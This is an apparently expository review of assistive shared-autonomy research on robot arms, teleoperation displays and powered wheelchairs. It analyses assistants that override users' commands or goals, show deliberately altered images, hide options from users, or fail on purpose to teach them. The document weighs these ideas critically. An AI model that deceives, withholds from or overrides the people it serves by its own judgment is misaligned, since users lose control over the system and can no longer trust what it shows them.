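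Suppose a user steers an arm by video and overestimates every distance by 50%. The mug is 40 cm from the gripper, so she believes it is 60 cm away. If she moves after a single look, she overshoots by 20 cm. The assistant can change how far away the mug looks. If both beliefs are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 cm, D_KL is the squared difference between their means, in centimetres, divided by 200.

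| Distance shown | Distance she believes | D_KL from the assistant's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm (the truth) | 60 cm | 2.0 |
| 30 cm | 45 cm | 0.125 |
| 26.7 cm | 40 cm | 0 |
| 20 cm | 30 cm | 0.5 |

The assistant therefore shows the mug at 40 / 1.5 = 26.7 cm, and she moves the right distance. With a live view she could correct herself as the gripper approached, so the 20 cm error is a worst case.

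### Learning how the user misreads the picture

The assistant has to learn the figure of 50% from her behaviour. After each task, it asks what she was trying to do and works out how a near-perfect user with that goal would act in each state. It then searches for the settings θ of the user model that make her actual actions most probable:

P(action | pictures; θ) = Σ P(action | state, goal) × b_θ(state | pictures)

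The sum runs over the possible states. The assistant uses the updated model in the next task and repeats the process.

Suppose the mug is 20 cm away and she moves the hand 30 cm. If people move the hand as far as they think they need to, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 cm, this movement is about 7 times as probable for someone who overestimates distances by 50% as for someone who sees them correctly. Two such movements are about 55 times as probable for the person who overestimates.

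The same overshoot could also come from a user who judges the distance correctly but thinks the arm moves less than it does. In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) distinguishes these errors with the example of someone using a camera drone to look for a herd of animals. The operator may misjudge from the image where the drone is, or mispredict what the joystick will do. Assistive state estimation assumes the first kind of error, so it could alter the image for a user who already interprets it correctly.

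Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related limit for a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds half the time and she mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes. It seems to her to succeed 60% of the time, so she chooses exactly as an accurate user would if it really did. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two users apart. Reddy's assistant has more information, because it has access to what the picture showed and asks about the goal. But if it has measured the distance wrongly, it may attribute its own error to the user.

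### Four tasks and twelve people

In the study by Reddy and colleagues, the same 12 people (11 men and one woman, average age 25) did all four tasks, none of which involved an assistive arm.

| Task | Source of the bias | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time | Imposed, and known to the assistant | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order (p < 0.01) |
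| Drive a car in a video game while the picture keeps freezing | Imposed delay; the assistant's model assumed that people would not allow for it | Showed a prediction of the current scene | Better driving score (p < 0.001) |
| Reach a place on a grid using descriptions of nearby objects | Imposed gaps in the user's map, which the assistant had to discover | Chose objects that were on the map and stood in only one place | Faster progress (p < 0.01) |
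| Keep a lunar lander level | Natural misreading of tilt, which the assistant had to learn | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Less tilt (p < 0.05) |

In the driving game, the picture switched between live and frozen every quarter of a second. The assistant had no newer image than the driver, but it could predict the current scene from the last image and the driver's recent steering. Without help, drivers strongly agreed that the picture was delayed (6.83 out of 7 on average), yet they steered as if it were current. Evidently, knowing that a view is wrong is not always enough to correct for it. With help, their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75, still slightly below neutral.

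The grid task is the most similar to the kitchen example. People had to work out their position and direction from text about one object at a time, using a map that left out a third of the objects. An assistant that assumed the map was complete often mentioned the missing objects, and people did not rate its guidance significantly better than none. After its model was fitted to data pooled across participants, the assistant learned to avoid those objects, and participants' agreement that they could often tell where they were rose from 5.50 to 6.83. However, the maps left objects out but contained no errors, so nobody began with a false belief like the one about the mug.

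Only the lander involved a bias that the researchers had neither created nor assumed in advance, though they did make the lander's body hard to see so that people would rely on the tilt indicator. Based on the fitted models, people seemed to underestimate the tilt the indicator showed, by amounts that varied from person to person. With the exaggerated indicator, people found it easier to tell when the lander was tilted, but not significantly easier to straighten it in time.

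The exaggerated indicator might have worked as a more noticeable alarm, without making users' estimates of the angle more accurate. Everyone played the assisted rounds last, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although performance was flat until the assistance began and then improved sharply. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what real users believed.

One simulated user had to find its way through a house with 1,640 possible combinations of position and direction, while an assistant told it about one visible object at a time. The assistant took the user's limits into account and mentioned distinctive things like gym equipment more often than walls or ceilings. The user's success rate rose from 73% to 100%, and its average number of steps fell from 71 to 39. Based on the average log-likelihoods, the typical probability that the user assigned to its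 true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49.

### When the correction goes wrong

People tend to underestimate distances in virtual-reality headsets. This natural bias could be used to test this kind of correction, though it is in the opposite direction to our example. *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* (Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer, 2023) cites a review in which people judged distances at 74% of their true length on average, and a later figure of 82% for the newest headsets.

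Zhang, Nordman and colleagues (2012), in *Minification affects verbal and action-based distance judgments differently in head-mounted displays*, shrank the image to 0.7 of its proper size, which makes things look farther away. Twenty-five people looked at a target and then walked to it with their eyes closed. They walked 76% of the distance with the accurate image and 95% with the shrunken one. But when other participants stated the distance aloud, their estimates averaged 74% and 77%, which was not a significant difference. So a false image can correct people's movements without correcting the distance they report, and a model with a single belief about distance would miss this.

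The correction also works only if the user has the bias. *The effects of minification and display field of view on distance judgments* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the team's earlier experiment with a different headset, in which people already judged distances accurately and shrinking the image made them overestimate. In our example, a user who judges distances accurately would see the mug at 26.7 cm and stop 13.3 cm short.

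The same thing would happen to a user who had lost her bias since the assistant fitted its model. Reddy and colleagues assume that users do not change in this way, and report that when users did adapt to the assistant, their performance tended to improve. Adaptation may be less helpful over longer use. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe experiments in which people walked while the scene moved past them faster or slower than they were walking, which changed how far they later walked in the real world. They also report that walking with an accurate view improves people's judgement of distance in a headset. Permanently correcting what a user sees could deprive her of that practice, as could permanently correcting her commands.

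The assistant's errors also reach the user. If it estimates the mug's distance as 45 cm instead of 40, it shows the mug at 30 cm, and she moves 5 cm too far. That is still better than the 20 cm error she would have made alone, and Reddy and colleagues argue that the assistant only has to be more accurate than the user. But people in the feeding study could see that the fork was not over the food. If the assistant replaces the whole picture, the gripper may appear to meet the mug when it has missed, and she could not tell that the assistant was at fault.

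### Reasons to hide something from a person one is helping

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant with exactly the same aims as the user would ever have reason to withhold information from her. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In the partially observable version, each may also see only part of the world. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if anyone who had it could produce the other from it, for example by blacking out part of a photograph.

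By this definition, shrinking every distance by the same factor is not interference, because anyone who knows the factor can undo it. Deleting the glass from the picture would be interference, even if the rest of the picture were accurate. The theory therefore defines interference as a loss of information, regardless of whether the picture is accurate.

Emmons and colleagues find three reasons to interfere. One is that the assistant may know something it cannot tell the user. In their example, the user is choosing among versions of a program, and the assistant hides the ones that will not work with her other software. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can tell her everything it knows. If she knows the assistant's rule for hiding versions, she gains information from the shorter list, because she can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. More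 generally, there is always a best pair of strategies for the user and the assistant in which the assistant's strategy as a whole does not interfere.

An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees to find out what she prefers. Suppose she must choose between two computers suited to the same kind of work. If the assistant makes one look suited to a different kind, it can learn from her choice which kind she prefers and choose better for her later. This reason for interfering also disappears if the user and the assistant can freely tell each other what they know.

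The remaining reason is that people choose imperfectly. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A user can learn which option is better from a short summary, and also by how much from a full manual. Emmons and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose badly when less is at stake, as in the exponential user models described earlier. With their rationality parameter at 1, a user who reads only the summary expects the better option to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual she gains 3.86 on average, because she picks the better option only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The gain from hiding information is small here and depends on that model of error.

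In their simulation, a user chose among five products and saw one part of each product's value. The assistant saw the other part for some of the products and could hide products from her. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products only lowered the payoff. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. Software can therefore decide the outcome by limiting what a user sees, without changing her commands.

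Telling the user about an alteration gives some protection. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, and they suggest that future systems disclose interference and let users override it. But disclosure could defeat a perceptual correction. If the user with the 50% bias knows that the assistant has shrunk the distance, she may see 26.7 cm as 40 cm, multiply by 1.5 to undo the shrinking, and end up at 60 cm again.

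### Marking the mug

The user in the kitchen interprets what she sees correctly, but the kettle hides the mug and her belief about it is out of date. The assistant can therefore correct her without showing anything false. It could draw the mug's outline in its true position, either on a tablet or over the real scene in augmented-reality glasses.

Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to the mug being on the right, while the user assigns only 5%. D_KL is about 2.9. If she expects markers to be right 99% of the time, seeing one raises her probability to about 84% and lowers D_KL to about 0.14. She can then push right for the mug or left for the glass, and the arm will follow her command. The marker also makes her commands easier to interpret. If she still pushes left, a robot that assumes she knows the layout will infer that she wants the glass, and this time it will probably be correct.

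The formula ignores goals, so it counts every false belief about the table equally. If the carer has also moved a salt cellar, the assistant might mark that first. Marking everything would clutter the view, so it would make sense to start with the objects the user is most likely to want, but this would again require estimating her goal.

Several studies have tested added cues of this sort, though not with users who were mistaken about where an object was. In *Comparison of Haptic and Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Assisting Tele-manipulation*, Lin, Krishnan and Li gave remote robot operators cues that included the target's location. *Exploring the Visual Space to Improve Depth Perception in Robot Teleoperation* compared three augmented-reality aids for positioning a gripper above an object, and the simplest, a circle, led to the most successful grasps. In *Visualizing Impedance Control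 in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026), 17 people finished lifting tasks in 24% less time when they could see the robot controller's target position, which is normally hidden. Their workload did not change significantly, and the display made no difference to sliding tasks.

A marker can also be wrong. If the robot's record of the table is out of date, the outline will direct a user who had the correct side to the wrong one. But she can still see the real table around the outline, and will discover the error once the kettle no longer blocks her view. In the feeding study, a marker at the food's recorded position would have appeared a centimetre away from the real bite. The user would then have seen why the fork kept going back, which the arm's motion alone did not show.

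## Guiding a user who has chosen a worse goal

A user can ignore a marker over the mug. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tried a more forceful way of changing her mind. The robot steers the arm towards a different object and observes whether she follows. They point out that hindsight optimization assumes the user is always right about her goal. In practice, she may choose an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one.

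Nikolaidis and colleagues give the example of a user who steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles. The robot ranks the right-hand bottle higher, perhaps because the left one is too heavy or its position is less certain. If the user is willing to change, the robot should keep steering towards the right-hand bottle. If she insists on the left one, it should comply, because people who lose trust in a robot may stop using it. They call this mutual adaptation.

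### A price on disagreement

The robot controls every movement of the arm and uses the user's joystick pushes only as evidence about her. A robot that maximised task performance alone would ignore her and always go to the better bottle. To prevent this, the researchers set a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step that clearly heads for a different bottle from hers. The extra point for reaching the better bottle outweighs the penalty for three such steps (0.96) but not four (1.28).

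Whether a disagreement is worth starting depends on how likely the user is to give in. Her adaptability is the probability that she switches to the robot's goal after a disagreement:

P(she switches to the robot's goal) = adaptability

P(she keeps her own goal) = 1 − adaptability

The model assumes that the user's adaptability stays fixed throughout the task and takes one of five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It also assumes that the user works out the robot's goal from its latest movement. A step to the right makes the goal obvious, but a step straight ahead could lead to either bottle.

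Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for each value of her adaptability. It moves right, and she refuses by pushing left again. The robot updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using 1 minus her adaptability as the chance that she refuses. The table shows what happens if she refuses three times.

| Adaptability | At the start | After one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
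| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that she switches next time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

If she had switched after the first disagreement, the chance of her switching again would have risen to 0.75. If she had refused once and then switched, it would have returned to 0.50.

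This calculation assumes that a push always reveals her goal. The full system estimates her goal and her adaptability together, because she may push the wrong way by accident. If that happens 10% of the time, one refusal lowers the chance of a switch to 0.30 instead of 0.25.

The robot does not always give way to a stubborn user. In simulations, some users with an adaptability of 0 still ended up at the bottle the robot preferred. They had moved straight ahead at first, and by the time the robot identified them as stubborn, the arm was so close to that bottle that the robot kept going.

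The size of the penalty matters even more. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied it in further simulations. With a penalty smaller than 0.32, the robot ignored users completely, however stubborn they were. At 0.45 or above, it almost always followed them. The value used in the experiment was therefore right at the edge of the range in which the robot ignored users completely, and the researchers had chosen that value instead of deriving it from the harm disagreement does to a user.

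### Fifty-one people and two bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method on 51 people with a real robot arm. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then set the other one as the better goal. They did this to imitate cases such as one bottle being heavier, but nothing was wrong with the person's choice. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots.

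| Robot | People | Went to the robot's preferred bottle | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to its preferred bottle | 18 | everyone, every time | significantly lower than with mutual adaptation (p = 0.010) |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | 12 at least once, 9 on the last attempt | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Follows the user | 17 | 2 at least once | highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation |

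Mutual adaptation scored significantly more points than following the user (p = 0.001) and significantly fewer than the robot that never gave way (p < 0.001). The scores depend only on how often the arm reached the bottle the researchers had labelled better, so they add little to the counts of who switched.

The trust ratings are more informative, but they don't show that guiding people doesn't reduce trust. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between guiding and following. The instructions may also have affected the comparison with the robot that never gave way. The researchers report warning the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they mention no such warning for the group using this robot, so surprise may explain some of that group's lower trust.

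Comments from a related online study in Nikolaidis's thesis suggest how people experience being led or resisted. The 69 participants clicked buttons to turn a table together with HERB, the robot from the blending study. When the robot never gave way, 20% of people criticised it, saying, for example, that it "was poorly designed". When it could adapt, 26% said that it had tried to anticipate their moves or had understood which way they wanted to go. Several people who followed the robot said only that it was programmed to move that way. Others wrongly supposed that it "was probably unable to move backwards".

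### Learning, deferring or giving up

A user may switch because she has learned something about the bottles, because she assumes the robot knows better, or because she is tired of resisting it. The model counts all three as adaptability. In the bottle experiment, the users' choice was not actually worse, so they cannot have learned that it was. They may have guessed at a reason, deferred to the robot or given up. At least three of the 12 who switched had gone back to their own bottle by the last attempt.

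There is some evidence that people switch out of deference to the robot. In an online table-turning study with 43 people, Nikolaidis found that people were more likely to switch if they initially trusted the robot more (p = 0.010) or had less confidence in their own ability (p = 0.008). *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added speech to the same task. Of 151 people, 60% switched when the robot used movement alone, and everyone switched when it could also tell them which way to turn the table. The instruction gave no reason, so it is unlikely to have taught them why the other way was better. One person thought that the robot "wanted to be in control".

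For a user to learn a fact, the robot has to do something that reveals it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 60 people who cleared a table alongside a robot. The robot could not lift the farther of two bottles unless the person first emptied the water from it, and it might knock a bin off the table unless the person moved the bin. The model assumed that a person who saw the robot try an action had a 90% chance of learning the best response to it, but learned nothing about the robot's other actions.

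Under this model, the robot can achieve a higher total score by failing on purpose at first. If it tries both bottles in the first round, the pair score 0 in that round but 4 in any later round in which the person knows what to do. Over three rounds, the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56, compared with 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78 if the robot takes only the nearer bottle each time. The researchers compared this approach with a robot that assumed people would learn everything from any one of its actions. When the robots had to infer what people had learned, the one that failed early scored 42% more on average.

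The other robot began with the nearer bottle, and six of the ten people who worked with it did not then realise that it couldn't lift the farther one. The remaining four emptied the bottle, but two of them said they did so because there was time, and gave no sign that they knew why it was necessary. A robot that watched only their actions would have concluded that these two had learned its limit.

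That mistake could matter later, when the same person has less time and leaves the bottle full. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) reports a similar risk for a robot that chooses its movements partly to communicate. If the robot wrongly assumes that people learn from these movements, it can do worse than a robot using simpler strategies.

In the kitchen, the robot could steer right towards the mug while the user pushes left. If she follows, she will see the mug once the arm is past the kettle and learn about the swap. But she may well refuse, because she remembers where the mug was and has no reason to doubt it. After a few refusals, the robot would classify her as stubborn and move the arm to the glass, treating her false belief about the table as a firm preference for the glass.

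### When the robot has ranked the goals wrongly

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the robot knows which goal is better. The rewards for the two goals are fixed at 11 and 10, so nothing the user does can change their ranking. Each time the user refuses the robot's guidance, the robot assigns a higher probability to the user being stubborn, but never to its own ranking being wrong.

Suppose the robot steers right because it missed the carer swapping the mug and glass back. If the user keeps pushing left, the robot will probably give way and she will get her mug, but if she defers, she will get the glass. People who trust the robot and doubt themselves are therefore the most exposed to its errors. Even when the robot gives way, her resistance does not correct its record of where the objects are, so it could steer right again next time.

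The bottle experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate the robot needs to be. Suppose one bottle really is worth one point more, and the robot is right in a proportion p of its disagreements with users. If 56% of users end up following it, as on the last attempt in the experiment, guidance changes the average result by 0.56 × (2p − 1) points compared with obeying everyone. At p = 0.9 the gain is 0.45 points. At p = 0.6 it is only 0.11, less than the penalty for one step of open disagreement. Below p = 0.5, guidance makes the average result worse. In a real kitchen, the stakes would also vary. Picking up the wrong bottle first may waste a few seconds, while an unstable grasp could spill hot water.

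### Users who plan around the assistance

Adaptability also depends on what people have learned about the robot. In another of Nikolaidis's online studies, 58 people turned the table with the robot and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway, and several explained that they had seen the robot give way before. Of those who had followed the robot with the table, half insisted on their own way in the hallway. Giving way to stubborn users can therefore teach them to resist the robot even when it is right.

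*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) found something similar in a lane-merging task, where people increasingly took advantage of a robot that yielded to them. They also trusted that robot most, giving it a median rating of 5, compared with 3 for one that adapted its influence and 2 for one that always tried to influence them. But the person and the robot compete for space when merging, whereas an assistive arm is supposed to serve its user.

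People also change how they steer when a robot assists them. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) asked 24 people to pop moving bubbles on a screen with a fast, hard-to-control ball. Each person played with direct control, with an equal blend of their input and the robot's, and with a robot that made all the movements and used their input only to infer which bubble they wanted. Scores rose with each increase in assistance.

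With direct control, people lined up particular bubbles or worked along the edges. With blending, many aimed at a cluster and left the fine steering to the robot. When the robot made all the movements, 18 people said they followed its lead, 10 said they pressed keys more or less at random, and 8 said they gave very little input. The key presses matched these accounts, as people changed direction significantly less with each increase in assistance.

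The robot in the bottle experiment also made all the movements and used people's input only as evidence of their goal. In that experiment, a push to the right might have come from someone who had stopped trying to steer, but the model would have counted it as a switch of goal. The comparison is imperfect because any bubble earned points, so people lost little by letting the robot choose.

In a second study, Aronson and Short made the assistance unhelpful. Thirty passers-by used a joystick to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a Kinova arm, while the assistance pulled the arm towards three false goals around the cups. When the person and the robot had equal control, people succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts. Those who succeeded at most once in their first four attempts then got a slower arm and 80% of the control, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Everyone picked up a cup at least once.

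Some people moved the arm around first to learn how it responded. Others looked for a position above a cup where the arm would stay nearly still, then started the descent from there. Success improved slightly with practice (p < 0.03), although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the joystick. The study shows that people can work around a robot with the wrong goals, at least in a simple task where they can see the error. It had no unassisted condition, so it doesn't measure how much the false assistance hurt performance.

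This weakens the common assumption that people give commands as if there were no assistance. A user may push only to cancel the robot's pull, as with the misplaced fork in the feeding study. A robot programmed with that assumption will infer that she wants something farther in the direction she is pushing.

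## Powered wheelchairs that brake or steer for the driver

The people who worked around the arm's false goals could experiment because a wrong movement only wasted their time. A powered wheelchair carries its driver, so if she drives at a step or a glass door she hasn't noticed, she can injure herself or someone standing in her way. Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, cite a British study in which more than 10% of users had an accident within four months of getting a powered chair.

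A powered wheelchair can usually stop safely. Indoor chairs move slowly, and standing still in a corridor is safe, though it may not be in a lift doorway or on a road crossing. Software can therefore prevent a collision without working out where the driver wants to go. But drivers need to get close to many of the things a chair should not hit, such as tables, desks and door frames. When a driver steers towards an obstacle, the joystick signal is the same whether they haven't seen it or want to reach it.

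### Stopping before contact

The simplest scheme leaves all the steering to the driver and blocks motion towards anything too close. Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, developed such a chair for people who often cannot have a powered wheelchair because of safety concerns. The software used a stereo camera to detect obstacles and could disable motion in any of three forward directions. This scheme can't get the driver's goal wrong because it doesn't estimate one. It protects her from an obstacle she hasn't seen, as long as the camera detects it, but it also stops her whenever she gets too close to something on purpose.

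A gentler version slows the chair first. Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues (2014), in *Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults*, used a chair that normally travelled at up to 0.3 metres per second, slowed within about 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at about 30 cm. The aim was to keep the driver at least two seconds away from a collision, which means

highest permitted speed = distance to the obstacle / 2 seconds

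The chair could move at 0.3 metres per second, its normal top speed, when an obstacle was 60 cm away, and at 0.2 metres per second when it was 40 cm away. The joystick vibrated whenever the chair was limiting the driver's speed, so a driver who had missed the obstacle got a warning before the chair stopped.

### A table the driver wants to reach

Suppose a driver wants to eat lunch at a table. To reach her plate, she needs the front of the chair to go 40 cm past the table's edge, with her knees under the top. She lines up correctly and pushes straight forward. The chair slows at 60 cm from the edge and stops at 30 cm, which leaves her 70 cm short. It continues to block her as she pushes forward.

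The driver knows where the table is, and the chair's sensors locate it correctly. The fault is in the chair's rule, which treats getting close to an object as hitting it. Better sensors would not help, and neither would correcting the driver's view of the room.

Mitchell and colleagues made an exception for parking. After the chair had stopped, the driver could continue towards the table at a very slow "docking" speed, which is tedious but lets her get close enough to eat lunch. If the speed were 5 cm per second, the last 70 cm would take 14 seconds, compared with a little over two seconds at the normal speed.

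The researchers knew where the driver was going, so they could allow the exception only where she needed it. A chair without that information would have to guess or allow slow approaches everywhere. If it allowed them everywhere, a driver who hadn't seen a low wall and kept pushing would touch it six seconds after the chair stopped. That is probably acceptable, because the stop has warned her and the bump would be mild. But a slow approach to a downward step could still tip the chair over the edge. It would make sense to allow slow approaches to solid objects but not to drops, if the sensors can tell them apart.

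These wheelchairs often can't detect the hazards that a driver has misjudged. Carlson and Demiris's chair used a laser scanner that swept a single flat plane, so it could not detect overhanging tabletops. The chair might let a driver dock at a table without trouble, but it would also let someone who had misjudged the table's height drive her knees into it. A scanner of this kind would also miss a downward step if it were mounted level. None of the user studies below included a drop, although a fall is among the worst things that can happen to a driver who has misjudged the floor ahead.

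### Steering around the obstacle

If a wheelchair only stops for an obstacle, the driver has to find her own way past. Carlson and Demiris's software searches for a safe direction instead. Ten times a second, it calculates the area the chair would cover in the next tenth of a second, plus a margin that grows with speed. If the scanner detects something in that area, the software tests directions increasingly far from the driver's choice, up to 45 degrees to either side, and takes the closest safe one.

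If a chair steers around obstacles, a driver who pushes towards a post she hasn't seen will swerve past it. This saves time, but she may never learn why the chair turned, and she could misjudge the same spot on the way back. The chair may also turn away from a wall when the driver wants to reach something on it. This is less of a problem if the chair responds only to obstacles a short distance ahead, because it can get close before it turns.

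Doorways are harder. The narrowest one in Carlson and Demiris's test left 10 cm to spare in total, or about 5 cm on each side. They report that an earlier chair needed at least 18 cm of clearance to get through gaps 70% of the time. To get the chair through the narrow door reliably, the software has to recognise that the driver is aiming for the opening and line the chair up in advance.

### Inferring the destination

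Carlson and Demiris gave the software a list of doorways, though the list could also include desks. For each one, it calculates a confidence, C, from the distance to the target and the angle between the chair's heading and the target:

C = exp(−distance) × exp(−(2/π) × angle)

If distance is in metres and the angle in radians, a doorway one metre straight ahead gets a confidence of 0.37. At 45 degrees to one side it gets 0.22, and at 90 degrees 0.14. Below 0.2, the software gives no help towards any target, so a driver heading somewhere else usually keeps normal control. Above 0.2, it picks the target with the highest confidence and blends its own command with hers:

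chair's command = G × (C × planned command + (1 − C) × driver's command)

G measures how far the driver is pushing the joystick in the direction of the planned path. It is 1 for a full push along the path, 0.5 for a full push at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Disagreement therefore slows the chair, and pushing at right angles to the path stops it, whereas a high α could keep the arm moving against the user's push. The driver can also reverse until the confidence falls below 0.2.

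This is a sensible safeguard against a wrong guess about the destination, but it doesn't protect a driver who is wrong about what is in her way. Suppose a carer has left a bucket just inside the bathroom. The software correctly infers that the driver is heading for the bathroom, and she pushes along the planned path because she expects a clear floor. Since her input agrees with the plan, the safeguard doesn't slow the chair, and only obstacle avoidance can prevent the collision.

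Picking a single target also ignores any uncertainty about what the driver intends. *User-adapted plan recognition and user-adapted shared control* (Demeester, Huntemann and colleagues, 2008) describes software that uses Bayes' rule and a model fitted to the individual driver to estimate which manoeuvre the driver has in mind. The software then considers all the possible manoeuvres when choosing its next action, much as hindsight optimization does with goals.

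A fitted model matters because the same push can mean different things from different drivers. Suppose a driver is equally likely to want the door ahead or the door on her left. A typical driver might push straight ahead 90% of the time when she wants the door ahead and 10% of the time when she wants the one on the left, so a straight push makes the door ahead 90% likely. Another driver's hand is too weak to push left reliably, so she pushes straight ahead 70% of the time when she wants the left-hand door. If she also pushes straight ahead 90% of the time when she wants the door ahead, a straight push from her makes that door only 56% likely.

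### Moving the goal instead of the command

Trautman objected that averaging the driver's command with the software's can cancel out two safe turns. A more common annoyance in cluttered places is that the software gives the driver's command so little weight that the chair stops responding to her. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) avoids this by using her steering to choose a place on the floor, called a local goal, while the software controls the motors.

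The local goal starts two metres from the chair. When the driver holds the joystick to the right, the goal swings to the right, and when she lets go, it stays in the direction she has chosen. If the goal lands on or near an obstacle, the software shifts it to clearer floor, combining the direction away from the obstacle with the direction in which she has recently been moving the goal. A planner then finds a safe path to the new position.

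Suppose a driver wants to turn right through a doorway and someone is standing beside it. Her steering sets the goal where that person is standing, so the software moves the goal into the doorway, and the chair turns right. With command blending, the software might judge the turn unsafe and ignore it, and the chair would continue past the door.

But goal blending does not help with docking, because it moves the goal off anything the sensors treat as an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues set it to favour places in front of obstacles, so the driver who wanted lunch would stop short of the table again. Their chair also keeps driving after she releases the joystick until she pulls back to brake, so if she let go because she had just noticed a step, the chair would keep moving towards it.

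The table compares the schemes, assuming that the sensors detect both the post and the tabletop.

| Scheme | Driver pushes towards a post she hasn't seen | Driver pushes towards a table to dock |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 30 cm | Chair stops | Chair stops too early |
| Stop, then creep | Chair stops, then touches the post gently if she keeps pushing | Chair docks slowly |
| Steer around obstacles | Chair swerves past | Chair may turn away |
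| Infer the destination | Obstacle avoidance has to protect her | Chair can guide her in if the table is on its list |
| Blend local goals | Chair heads for clear floor near the post | Chair heads for clear floor in front of the table |

### Results with able-bodied volunteers

Carlson and Demiris asked 21 able-bodied people aged 17 to 47 to drive a powered wheelchair around an office and through three doorways while pressing a button whenever part of a screen lit up. Without help from the wheelchair, 76% of them had at least one collision. With help, there was only one collision, which the researchers traced to a broken front wheel. Help added an average of 3.7 seconds to a run that took 32.6 seconds without it. With help, people also reacted faster to the screen while going through doorways, in 521 milliseconds instead of 706 (p = 0.045), and agreed less strongly that they had to concentrate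 hard on driving.

They also looked around less, with 16 to 18% less variation in where they looked. An earlier study of the same approach, *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* (2009), had instead found that drivers' eye movements became more frequent and more chaotic with help, which the researchers took as a sign that people need a correct idea of what the assistance does. Carlson and Demiris suggest that drivers became more comfortable once the chair could also avoid obstacles. Looking around less is a benefit if the chair detects every hazard, but if it misses tabletops, a driver who has stopped checking is less likely to notice one herself.

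Jiang and colleagues compared goal blending with command blending in a simulator. Their 20 participants were students, 15 men and five women, who had not used either system before. The command-blending method gave more weight to the driver or the software, depending on which was steering more efficiently, according to Robohub's *Shared control for wheelchairs*. Participants tried to follow paths marked on the floor, but the software had no information about these paths. One led through a clear doorway and the other through a doorway with two people standing nearby.

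At the clear doorway the methods performed about equally well. At the crowded one, people had to back up an average of 2.29 times with command blending and 0.12 times with goal blending. With goal blending they also finished sooner, steered less and stayed closer to the marked path (p ≤ 0.05 for each). That path was free of collisions, so the command-blending software was overruling drivers who were right. Everyone who backed up with goal blending had used command blending first, and said they had stepped in early because they expected another failure.

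The study is good evidence that goal blending responds better to drivers who have chosen a safe route, though the result might differ with a less cautious form of command blending. It doesn't show what happens when drivers choose an unsafe route.

In *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the software was less reliable than the driver. The chair plans a route to a destination the driver selects, and the driver can alter the route with the joystick at any time. The more often the driver gives commands, the more the route follows them. A planner then follows the combined route and tries to avoid obstacles. Twenty-one able-bodied adults drove about 25 metres along a corridor, past eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures, twice in each of three modes.

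| Measure | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Share of time using the joystick | 61.2% | none | 14.0% |
| People who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving (p < 0.001) but not significantly fewer than manual driving (p = 0.126). The study therefore shows that drivers can correct a chair that drives badly by itself, but not whether the chair made them safer. Shared control was also faster than manual driving, but practice may explain the difference, because everyone drove manually first and used shared control last. The average times exclude nine runs that ended early after a collision, five of them with shared control.

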